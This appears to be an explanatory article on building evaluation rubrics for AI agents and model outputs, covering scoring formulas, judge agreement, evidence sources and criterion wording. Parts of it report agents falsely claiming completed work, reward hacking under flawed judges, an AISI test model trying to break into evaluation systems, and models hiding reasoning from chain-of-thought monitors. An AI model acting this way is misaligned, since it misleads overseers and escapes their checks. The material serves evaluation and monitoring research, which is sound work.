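# Designing Evaluation Rubrics for AI Agents and Language Model Outputs

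## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays and exams. In artificial intelligence, the work is either a text that a language model wrote or a task that an agent carried out. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to look up records, send messages or move money. Rubrics are most useful when there is no single right answer, as with medical advice, or when a task has several parts that can go wrong separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls for criteria that are written out in words, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking.

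A criterion is one statement about the output or the run, such as "the refund went to the right card". A judge, which can be a person, an ordinary program or a large language model (an LLM judge), decides whether the statement is true. The judge's decision on one criterion is a verdict, usually recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each criterion also has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts toward the score.

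### A refund

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A staff member asks it to refund order 4417 ($48.20) to the card the customer paid with and to email the customer the amount refunded.

In a good run, the agent makes three tool calls. It first looks up order 4417 in the shop's system, which returns the total, the customer's email address and the card. It then refunds $48.20 to that card through the payments system and receives a confirmation. Finally, it emails the customer. It then tells the member of staff, "I have refunded $48.20 for order 4417 and emailed the customer." By then, the payments ledger, the shop's record of every charge and refund, has a new line with the order number, amount and card, and the mail system has a copy of the email.

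A simple rubric for this task has four criteria of equal weight:

1. The amount of the refund is right.
2. The refund went to the right card.
3. The email states the amount actually refunded.
4. No other order changed.

### From verdicts to a score

The usual score multiplies each verdict by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

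Here w is a weight, v is a verdict and n is the number of criteria. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the division lets us compare scores between a task with four criteria and a task with twenty. Some researchers choose weights that add up to 1, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does, so they don't need the division.

Suppose the agent swaps two digits and refunds $42.80. The refund goes to the right card, no other order changes, and the email gives the amount as $42.80. The first criterion fails and the other three pass, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The email passes because the third criterion compares it with the ledger, not the task. If the email had said $48.20, that criterion would also have failed and the score would have been 0.5. The score also depends on the weights. If the amount had weight 3 and the other criteria had weight 1, the run with the accurate email would score 3/6,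 or 0.5, instead of 0.75.

Criteria can also describe faults, and the scoring formula must specify how to count them. In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give faults negative weights, so that each fault present lowers the sum, then divide by the total of the positive weights and limit the result to between 0 and 1. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give credit for each fault avoided and divide by the total size of all the weights. The two rules can give the same response different scores. If a rubric has two merits and one fault, each with a weight of size 1, a blank page has no merits and commits no fault, so it scores 0 under the first rule and 1/3 under the second.

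Both rules are still sums, so they assume that each criterion contributes independently and linearly, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) explains. A refund of the right amount to a stranger's card scores three quarters, the same as a perfect refund with a misstated email, although the shop would surely not consider them equally bad.

### Analytic and holistic rubrics

The refund rubric is analytic, meaning that the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and the score is calculated from those verdicts. With a holistic rubric, the judge assesses everything at once and gives one overall grade, say 7 out of 10. Holistic grading is quicker and lets the judge consider things that nobody thought to list, but a developer can't tell from a 7 whether the agent picked the wrong card or wrote a clumsy email. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate verdicts let a researcher find unreliable criteria by measuring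 agreement on each one, and that they reduce the risk of one quality affecting the judge's view of another.

In education, a full rubric describes several levels of performance for each criterion, and a plain list of yes-or-no items is called a checklist. By that stricter standard, most of the rubrics that AI researchers now use are weighted checklists. Chen and colleagues class them as "atomic", the most fine-grained kind of rubric, and regard holistic grading more as a precursor to rubrics than as a kind of rubric.

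Until about 2023, according to Chen and colleagues, AI developers relied largely on overall judgements and simple preference signals, which gave little insight into why a model had failed. Language models then became good enough to apply written criteria themselves, and researchers began writing such criteria. For HealthBench, a 2025 test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Rubrics were soon used in training as well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the weighted score as the signal from which a model learns, and a year later *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described the practice as standard for tasks without verifiable answers.

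### What the judge looks at

A judge scoring a written answer has only the text, while a judge scoring an agent's run can examine the final output, the trace and the end state. The final output is what the agent hands over at the end, in this case its closing message. The trace records the run's messages, tool calls, tool responses and any screenshots. The end state is the condition of the ledger, the mailbox and the order records after the run, checked independently of anything the agent says.

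These can disagree. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the grade should depend on whether a reservation exists in the database. (Anthropic calls the end state the "outcome" and the trace the "transcript".) The guide also sketches a test for a customer refund, much like the one above, that uses several kinds of evidence. A program checks that the refund has gone through, a second check looks in the trace for identity verification and a refund of at most $100, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy.

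The judge can be very simple when it can inspect the end state. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, the test system waits for the agent to stop, saves any open work if necessary, and runs a list of checking commands. The score is the share of checks that pass, which is the formula above with equal weights and a program as judge. Many judges have to work from the trace instead, and *VeriCUA* (2026) points out that recorded screens and actions can be incomplete. But the trace also shows how the agent went about the task, which the Universal Verifier, the judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), scores separately from the result.

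### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability means that regrading the same work gives the same score. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to rater agreement for medical researchers, distinguishes agreement between graders from the consistency of a single grader, and warns against taking the latter for granted. One study of bone-density X-rays found coefficients for single-grader consistency ranging from 0.15 to 0.90. Graders also disagree more when they have to make fine distinctions, such as how red a wound is, than when they record something clear-cut, such as whether a patient survived.

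Validity means that a score measures what it is meant to measure, and it depends on how the score is used. Golden West College's *What is a valid rubric*, a handout for teachers, gives the example of using a mathematics rubric to place students in an English class, which is invalid however good the rubric is. A reliable score can still be invalid. If the refund rubric's only criterion were that the closing message reports a refund, judges would agree nearly every time, but the score would measure what the agent writes about refunds rather than whether it issued one.

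The obvious measure of reliability is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each read 100 refund emails and decide whether each email states the amount actually refunded. Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10. They disagree on the other 20, each saying yes to 10 of them. Observed agreement is therefore 80%. Each grader said yes 80% of the time, so if they had guessed independently at that rate, they would both say yes in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say no in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

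The gap between percent agreement and kappa is widest when one verdict is rare. *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter, describes two hypothetical radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal and never pick the same one. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, but their kappa is slightly below zero. This matters for rubrics because a good agent passes most criteria, so a judge that always said yes would agree with a careful grader most of the time. LLM judges show the gap too. Rao and Callison-Burch had two of them grade research reports against 931 criteria, and the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

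In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch labeled kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". McHugh thinks this is far too generous where health is at stake and would place little confidence in anything below 0.60. But kappa is calculated as if graders guess independently of each other, at rates that match their overall habits. Trained graders mostly do not guess this way, so kappa can understate real agreement. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and percent agreement, which seems right for rubrics as well.

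Kappa treats the two graders as equals. If one is a trusted reference, it makes sense to ask which way the other errs. A false positive is a verdict of "met" when the criterion does not hold, and a false negative is the reverse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several LLM judges with the majority vote of three stronger ones on answers to medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, gave false positives on 10.3% of all verdicts and false negatives on 6.8%. Nearly all of the errors by another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, were false positives, which made up 37.1% of its verdicts, compared with 1.0% for false negatives.

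### Comparing systems and training them

Developers use rubric scores to compare systems and to reward a model in training. Flaws in the scores matter less for comparison, because a flaw that raises every score by a similar amount does little harm to a ranking. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of research reports, one judge gave OpenAI's system 0.62 and the other gave the same work 0.77. But the second judge gave all three systems higher scores, and both judges ranked them in the same order, though they disagreed on whether the gap between the top two was larger than chance would explain.

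Training is different because the model being graded changes in response to the grades. In reinforcement learning, the usual set-up, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely in future. An answer that scores above average because of a judge's mistake gets the same boost. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to cancel over many updates because it favours no particular kind of answer, but the model can learn the bias, which favours the same kind every time. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the bias part of the score while true quality stays the same or falls.

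Yang and colleagues observed this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had both that judge and a stronger one, at twenty times the price, grade the model's answers on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have been lower but would still have risen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the answers changed, though the answers had also become more uniform and template-like.

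A better judge helps up to a point. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria for which a model in training had just begun to receive credit, and measured how often all three of their reference judges rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical prompts, the share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With a much stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But when the reference judges compared the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model, their preference depended on whether they had the rubric. With it, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts; without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate and far less concise. LLM judges are known to favor long answers, so their own bias probably doesn't explain this result. The more likely cause is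 the rubric, which mostly rewarded answers for including things.

A judge might mark a criterion for the refund agent as met whenever the closing message reports a refund. If the rubric is used to compare systems, this overrates any system that sometimes reports refunds it never made, but the ranking may still be correct if such systems are rare. In training, the agent also earns the point when it reports a refund it never made, and the next update makes it more likely to do so again.

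## What evidence makes a criterion checkable

An LLM judge will give a verdict on almost any criterion, including one it has no means of knowing about. If the refund rubric contained the line "The customer was happy with the refund", a judge with only the agent's trace would still answer yes or no, and the answer would count toward the score like any other. A criterion is checkable if the verdict can rest on something better than a guess. That takes three conditions:

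1. The record of the run holds evidence that bears on the criterion.
2. The judge can see that evidence.
3. The rubric states an observation that would settle the verdict.

The record here means everything that remains from the run, including the final output, the trace, the end state and any logs from the services the agent used.

The criterion "The refund went to the right card" meets all three conditions if the payments ledger lists a card for every refund, the judge can read the ledger, and the rubric says to compare that card with the one on order 4417. If the shop keeps no ledger, the judge has little evidence except the agent's word. If there is a ledger but the judge sees only the agent's closing message, the judge has to guess at something the ledger would show. And if the criterion says only that the agent "handled the refund properly", a judge who can read the ledger still can't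 tell whether two refunds of $24.10 would count as proper.

The observation that settles a criterion must be able to show that it failed as well as that it passed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test this. The criterion's writer grades a sample response by hand and checks that the LLM judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to "his heart". After the writer changed the criterion to specify repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables, the judge graded both versions correctly. The paper also describes putting the correct answer in any factual criterion, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on recall. By that standard, "The amount of the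 refund is $48.20" is better than "The amount of the refund is right".

### Objective, machine-checkable and easy to agree on

"Checkable" and "objective" mean different things. A statement is objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's taste. "The money reached the customer's bank by Friday" is objective, but someone who has only the shop's records can't check it, because those records end at the shop's own payments system. "The email is polite" is partly a matter of taste, but a rubric can make it checkable by saying what counts as polite, for example that the email greets the customer by name and apologises. The criterion then covers something narrower than politeness.

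A criterion is machine-checkable if an ordinary program can decide it. Many checkable criteria are not machine-checkable, because someone has to read and understand a text to check them. A criterion can also be machine-checkable without being worth checking. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, has 25 types of constraint that a program can verify, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can write nonsense and still pass, as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c". The program checks those constraints correctly, but the score has low validity because it is weak evidence of whether the model did what the user wanted.

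Agreement between judges doesn't prove that a criterion is checkable, because judges can agree by sharing an assumption. Disagreement is still a warning, and Anthropic suggests that a good task is one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* quotes an annotator who graded a run in which the agent had to find UPS drop-off points and their services. The annotator at first gave credit because the services sounded like the ones UPS normally offers, but then found that none of them appeared in any screenshot. A colleague with the same general knowledge might well have made the same mistake and agreed with the first verdict.

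### What each part of the record can prove

For the refund, there are four places to look.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | What the agent told the staff member | Whether any of it is true |
| Trace | Which calls the agent made, in what order, and what replies came back | Whether the services did what the replies said, and anything the agent did by a route that the trace doesn't cover |
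| Service logs | Which requests the payments and mail systems received, with amounts and addresses | Whether the requests succeeded and the changes lasted |
| End state | What the ledger, mailbox and order records contain after the run | How they came to be that way, and any change that the agent made and then undid |

The trace and the service logs usually match, but they can differ because they come from different sources. If the agent writes a script that issues five refunds, the trace may contain one command while the payments log has five requests. The log and the end state can differ too. The payments system might receive a correct request and decline it because the card has expired, which leaves a request in the log but no new line in the ledger. Or the agent might change order 4418 by mistake and then restore it, which leaves two requests in the log but no difference in the order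 records.

The best evidence depends on the criterion. The ledger is enough to check the amount and the card, but only the trace or the logs can show whether the agent looked up the order before paying. If the criterion is that the agent told the staff member how much it refunded, the closing message is the best possible evidence. In another run from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the user wanted a list of Brooklyn neighborhood maps. The agent found the right page and extracted the names, but the run failed because it never gave the user the list. The annotator nearly passed the run because the information was all in the trace.

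For everything else, the agent's report proves only that the agent made it. Evidence is useful to the extent that it would have looked different if the criterion had not been met. The agent would have written the same "I have refunded $48.20 for order 4417" if the payments system had declined the request and the agent had overlooked the error.

False reports of this kind are not rare. For *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 agent tasks, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM sort 648 cases in which a model failed the same task in all three attempts. In 14.2% of them, the main fault was that the agent declared the job complete without attempting some required steps, and in another 2.5% it reported an action it never carried out. A judge that believed the agent could therefore have passed about one in six of these failures. Smaller falsehoods are more common. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for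 Computer Use Agents*, the Universal Verifier found between 0.4 and 0.5 invented or contradicted claims per run for a GPT-5-based agent across three sets of web tasks, and roughly twice as many for Fara-7B, a much smaller model.

### How Claw-Eval ties criteria to evidence

Claw-Eval collects its evidence from outside the agent's reach. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Imitation services, such as email, a calendar or a customer database, run outside the sandbox, and each one logs every request. The test software also records the trace outside the sandbox, where the agent can't see it. The software waits until the agent has stopped before it brings in the grading scripts and reference answers, runs its checking commands and collects the files the agent produced. This last set of evidence, called the environment snapshot, corresponds to the end state.

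The 300 tasks have 2,159 criteria, about seven each, and every criterion draws on the trace, the logs or the snapshot. The grader also stores the evidence behind each verdict. In the refund example, it would keep the ledger line next to the verdict on the card, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can check the line instead of regrading the run. Two auditors who reviewed the rubrics of 180 tasks still found five tasks whose criteria did not properly rest on evidence available to the grader.

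Ye and colleagues tested how well an LLM judge did without the logs and snapshots. They gave the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, their grader's source code and the full transcript of each run, including every tool call. Over more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system had found. It also missed 15 of 118 robustness problems, which concern recovery from errors such as a service timing out. Two people reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which grader had given which verdict. They agreed with the full system on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 robustness cases. With nine more models included, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39%.

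Giving the judge the complete logs did not improve its grading. When Ye and colleagues tried this, it missed the same 12 violations and one more robustness problem than before, and it raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs where it had previously raised none. The full system did better because it ran its safety rules as code. A program compares the details of every call with a list of forbidden actions, whereas the judge did not apply the same rules reliably over a long text and sometimes explained away what the agent had done. In their abstract, Ye and colleagues attribute the misses to grading that ignores the agent's trajectory, but this doesn't fit their own follow-up, since the judge had the trajectory from the start.

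Pasting a log into a model's input does not meet the condition that the judge can see the evidence if the model can't reliably find and use the relevant line. The experiment used only one fairly cheap judge, and a stronger one might miss less. It also started from violations that the code had flagged, so it provides little evidence about violations that the code missed, and there probably are some. The reviewers also looked at 50 cases that both graders had called clean, and disagreed with that label in two of them.

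### When code should check and when a judge is needed

Ye and colleagues argue that a program should check any criterion that can be written as a rule, and an LLM judge should handle the rest. Anthropic gives much the same advice. Code is fast, cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce scientific results. A researcher found several faults in the test, including a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive agent set-up, it scored 95%.

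Code can check three of the four refund criteria by comparing an amount, a card and a set of order records. The email is harder to check with code, because a program that searches it for "48.20" would reject "forty-eight dollars and twenty cents" and accept "we were unable to refund $48.20". It makes sense to have a program read the refunded amount from the ledger and write it into the criterion, and then have an LLM judge decide whether the email tells the customer that the shop refunded that amount. The judge then only has to read one short text and doesn't need to search a log.

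A criterion that needs a judge can still be checked against a fixed reference. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent watches a video of a home and draws a floor plan. The judge checks the drawing against a list of nine objects, how many of each there should be, and ten statements about which object lies in which direction from another. In one run, the agent got eight of the nine objects and four of the ten directions right. A judge asked only whether the plan was accurate would have had to decide how much the wrong directions mattered when nearly all the objects were right.

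LLM judges seem to do well on criteria like these. On 300 randomly chosen criteria that needed judgement, the judges in Claw-Eval gave exactly the same score as human graders 95% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and a random sample includes many easy cases. Still, Gemini-3-Flash judged two thirds of these criteria, and the same model missed 12 of 27 safety violations. It appears to be much better at comparing work with a reference than at searching a long record for a rule violation.

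Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, since a judge that must choose between yes and no may invent a reason. An "Unknown" also shows the developer that the criterion was not checkable for that run. If a criterion repeatedly gets that answer, its wording or the record given to the judge probably needs fixing.

### Finding the evidence in a long run

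Agents that operate a computer through its screen leave a record that consists largely of screenshots, often dozens. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a test of web agents, reads them all, or only the last 30 if there are too many. WebJudge, a later system, rates each screenshot for relevance to the task and keeps only the few it rates highest. Both approaches can lose evidence. If the agent saw a price early on, the screenshot showing it may fall outside the last 30, or WebJudge may rate it below several screenshots of the checkout page and discard it.

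The Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, matches screenshots to criteria. A model scores each screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each criterion. In one example, the user wants to go on Amazon and buy the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health*. A screenshot from the middle of the run scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, and the last screenshot scores the reverse. The system then takes the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, and a model extracts the evidence from them, one criterion at a time. For a run with 47 screenshots, three criteria and a limit of five screenshots per criterion, it read ten different screenshots closely. The whole process took 65 model calls, most of which could run at the same time.

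The system is meant to catch every relevant screenshot. It looks at each one once, but a mistakenly low score in the matrix can still keep a screenshot from closer reading. It also favors later screenshots when scores are tied, and drops weak early ones when a strong later one exists. This makes sense for a criterion about the final outcome, but it could discard the evidence for a criterion about something that happened briefly in the middle of a run.

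The Universal Verifier also scores the rubric twice. On the first pass, the judge sees only the text of the agent's actions and claims, because a judge with screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim that the agent had no basis for making. On the second pass, the judge also sees the screenshots, compares the claims with them, and relies on the screenshots where the two conflict. Any difference between the passes marks a claim for closer inspection.

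In one run, the user wanted a summary of an image-captioning model and its performance. The agent opened the model's research paper, which reports in its abstract a 2.8% improvement in CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. The agent reported "+6.2%". Nothing looks wrong from the text alone, because the agent visited the right source and gave a plausible figure, but the screenshot of the abstract shows that the figure is false. A person skimming the run would probably have missed the error.

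The exact benefit of these methods is unclear. On two sets of runs, the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8% of those that people had labeled failures. WebVoyager's judge passed 10% and 28%, even with the same underlying model. But the Universal Verifier also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people had labeled successes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* credits the improvement to the whole design, including better rubrics, and does not measure the separate effects of the matrix and the second pass.

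### Proving that something did not happen

The criterion "No other order changed" requires evidence that something did not happen. A judge could check the trace for calls that touch another order, but would miss changes if the trace is incomplete. A program that compares every order record before and after the run is much more reliable, provided nobody else was using the system at the time. This is one reason to test agents in an isolated copy of the system. If changes that the agent later reversed also matter, the program needs the service logs too.

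In general, missing evidence counts against an event only if the event would have left evidence in the places someone checked. The Universal Verifier applies this idea to the agent's own claims. If an agent looks through all of a business's pages, finds no way to book and reports that there is no online booking, the judge accepts the report. If an agent asked to name the top team in the NHL's Western Conference checks only one of the conference's two divisions, the judge marks it down. A weakness of the rule is that it also depends on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist", so the judge must again rely on background knowledge, which misled the UPS annotator.

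Broad negatives such as "The agent did nothing harmful" are worse, since no observation could establish a pass. Claw-Eval replaces them with 125 specific prohibitions spread over 86 tasks, for example against emailing someone the task never authorised or closing a support ticket while the problem remains. Code searches the tool calls and logs for each one. A clean result then means that the agent did none of the listed things, which is a smaller claim than harmlessness but one that the record can support. (The Universal Verifier adds a separate search for side effects that nobody listed in advance.)

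A search that can miss cases gives a minimum count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and refined it several times. AISI still describes the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Intentions and alternatives considered

Two runs can contain identical calls, messages and ledger entries but come from different intentions, if it makes sense to speak of an agent's intentions. A criterion such as "The agent meant to protect the customer's privacy" therefore fails the first condition. The usual fix is to replace the intention with something an agent with that intention would do.

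In one Claw-Eval task, an email tells the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people called Zhang, in three departments. The rubric checks whether the agent writes to any of them without asking, rather than whether it noticed the ambiguity. An agent that does so gets zero, and nine of the 14 models got zero in all three attempts. Another task, a consultation about paying off a mortgage early, lists four facts the agent has to obtain, such as the interest rate and the outstanding principal, and the judge scores how fully the agent's questions cover the list. Because the list is written before the run, the score doesn't depend on what the judge thinks the agent should have asked.

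"The agent considered alternatives" also needs rewriting, perhaps as "The agent opened at least three listings before choosing" or "The report names one option that the agent rejected and gives a reason". Both are checkable, but an agent could meet either one without weighing its options, for example by opening three listings and ignoring two. It's often better to check the choice itself. In an example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, which impressed an annotator, but then chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. That run might well have passed a criterion about considering alternatives, but it would have failed "The filtered results contain no cheaper car than the one chosen".

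A model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem, may contain more direct evidence of its intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. If the refund agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, this is strong evidence that the omission was deliberate, but a judge learns very little if the agent writes nothing about the check.

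### Actions outside the log

A log records only what happens on the system that keeps it. In one AISI test of hacking skills, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. According to AISI, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off an alert from a security system that had nothing to do with grading. A rubric that relied on records from inside the test environment could easily have missed what happened on the outside service.

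"The agent contacted nobody except the customer" is checkable only if the test environment blocks or records every route by which the agent could reach someone. If the refund agent can open a web browser, the shop's mail log isn't enough, because the agent could send a message through a web form. The developer can disable the browser, record its traffic, or narrow the criterion to "The shop's mail system sent one message, to the customer". Narrowing the criterion takes the least work, but a pass would then not show that the agent contacted no one else.

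### Reasoning that the model did not write down

A judge can't read reasoning that a model never put into words, and such reasoning is growing more common. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't shape the text can't easily hide things in it. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was reporting that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

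AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier reached about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

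The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining, measured by how well they predict text, can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it does write.

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the model failed to consider it, and it is getting weaker. Suppose a criterion says that the refund agent "considered whether the customer was entitled to a refund". A capable agent might consider this without writing about it, and so fail the criterion. In training, the criterion would reward the agent for writing a sentence about entitlement, whether or not the sentence affected its decision.

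It is safer to test for the difference the reasoning should make. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. A developer could give the agent two nearly identical refund requests, one for an order just inside the shop's refund period and one for an order just outside it, and check the ledger after each. An agent that refunds the first and declines the second has responded to the deadline, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. The agent could get one pair right by luck, so the developer would want several pairs with different dates and amounts.

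## How to write a criterion, and from what

Even with all the evidence, a judge will give unreliable verdicts if a criterion is vague, and misleading ones if it tests for something the task didn't require. Careful wording fixes vagueness. Deciding what to test for is harder, and researchers disagree about whether the writer should look at any answers before writing the criteria.

### Wording

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, gives rules that most other guides share. Each criterion should test one requirement, include all the information needed to grade it, define what counts as a pass, and make sense without reference to other criteria.

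An atomic criterion tests exactly one thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad criterion, which requires an answer both to name George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms. If an answer does only one of these, a judge limited to yes or no has to decide whether half is enough. Two judges may decide differently even though both read the answer correctly. Splitting the criterion in two avoids this problem because the judge can mark each part separately.

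A criterion is self-contained if it includes the facts a judge needs to apply it. For example, "The amount of the refund is $48.20" gives the judge the correct amount. This matters most when the judge sees little else. In Rubricon, the judge gets the response and a single criterion without the task, so it could not grade a criterion like "Answers the user's second question".

Suppose someone adds a fifth criterion to the refund rubric, and the shop made the refund on Monday, March 2. The criterion improves in three steps:

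1. The first draft is "The email properly explains the refund and its timing."
2. Splitting it gives two criteria, one of which is "The email properly explains the timing of the refund."
3. Adding the missing fact gives "The email says that the money will reach the card within five business days."
4. Adding a pass condition gives "The email says that the money will reach the card within five business days, or by March 9. It fails if it gives a different time or none."

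The judge no longer has to guess what "properly" means, look up the shop's usual timing, or decide whether a date is as good as a number of days. But the criterion now fits only this order, so someone has to write a new version for every task. Splitting the criterion in two also gives the email more influence on the score, unless the writer halves the weight of each part.

### How far to split

An atomic criterion tests a single requirement, even if checking it means comparing two figures. "The email states the amount actually refunded" is atomic, although the grader has to compare the email with the ledger. If we split it into "The email states an amount" and "The ledger shows a refund", an email with the wrong amount would pass both.

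Splitting criteria into single facts also becomes impractical for long pieces of work. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on professional finance tasks, avoids it because a complex task would need more than 1,000 criteria. Its rubrics have between 38 and 49. It allows graded criteria, such as one that gives a report a point for each of four risk measures it lists (volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta), but rules out criteria with nothing to count or compare, such as a demand that the analysis be deep and thorough.

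The graded version keeps most of the benefit of atomic criteria, because the judge still makes four yes-or-no decisions and adds them up. But a developer who sees a score of 3 can't tell which measure is missing unless the judge records it. The main saving is a shorter rubric, which matters if experts have to review it. Tkachenko and colleagues also want no more criteria than needed, since each one costs money to apply and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

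### Leaving the standard unstated

Leaving a fact out of a criterion does the most harm when the judge is unlikely to know it. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with a rubric for each. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The answers are nicknames based on the notes' colors, red and green.

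Most of the criteria for this question are explicit. One gives the nickname for the 25,000-dinar note, so the judge only has to look for it in the answer. But the criterion that the answer should use authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing is implicit, because a judge must already know how Iraqis speak to apply it.

Abdoli and colleagues had five language models grade the answers and measured how far, on average, each model's percentage scores were from the experts'. All five were further off on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4, the most accurate judge, was off by 12.2 points on cultural questions and 8.2 on linguistic ones. Abdoli and colleagues attribute the larger errors on cultural questions to implicit criteria. The comparison supports this only indirectly, because both groups of questions have explicit and implicit criteria. Only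 one expert graded each answer, so some of the difference between the models' scores and the experts' may be the expert's own error.

The benchmark's writing rules require each criterion to spell out any cultural knowledge it depends on, and the criterion about authentic dialect doesn't. A writer could fix this by listing everyday Iraqi words that the answer should use instead of their standard Arabic equivalents. As with politeness in the refund email, the criterion would then be narrower, and an answer could pass while still sounding stilted to an Iraqi. If the narrower version misses too much, it's better to keep the original and have a native speaker apply it.

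### Asking for more than the task does

The criterion about refund timing is now clear, but it doesn't belong in the rubric. The staff member asked the agent to email the amount and said nothing about when the money would arrive. Unless the shop's standing instructions tell the agent to mention the timing, an agent that leaves it out has done the job. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* calls unrequested requirements like this phantom criteria and reports that language models frequently write them.

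In one of its examples, a user wanted to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then songs on Spotify by any of the artists performing. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the music. The agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed. A later rubric dropped these three phantom criteria, which lowered the total to 6 points, and the same run passed with 5.

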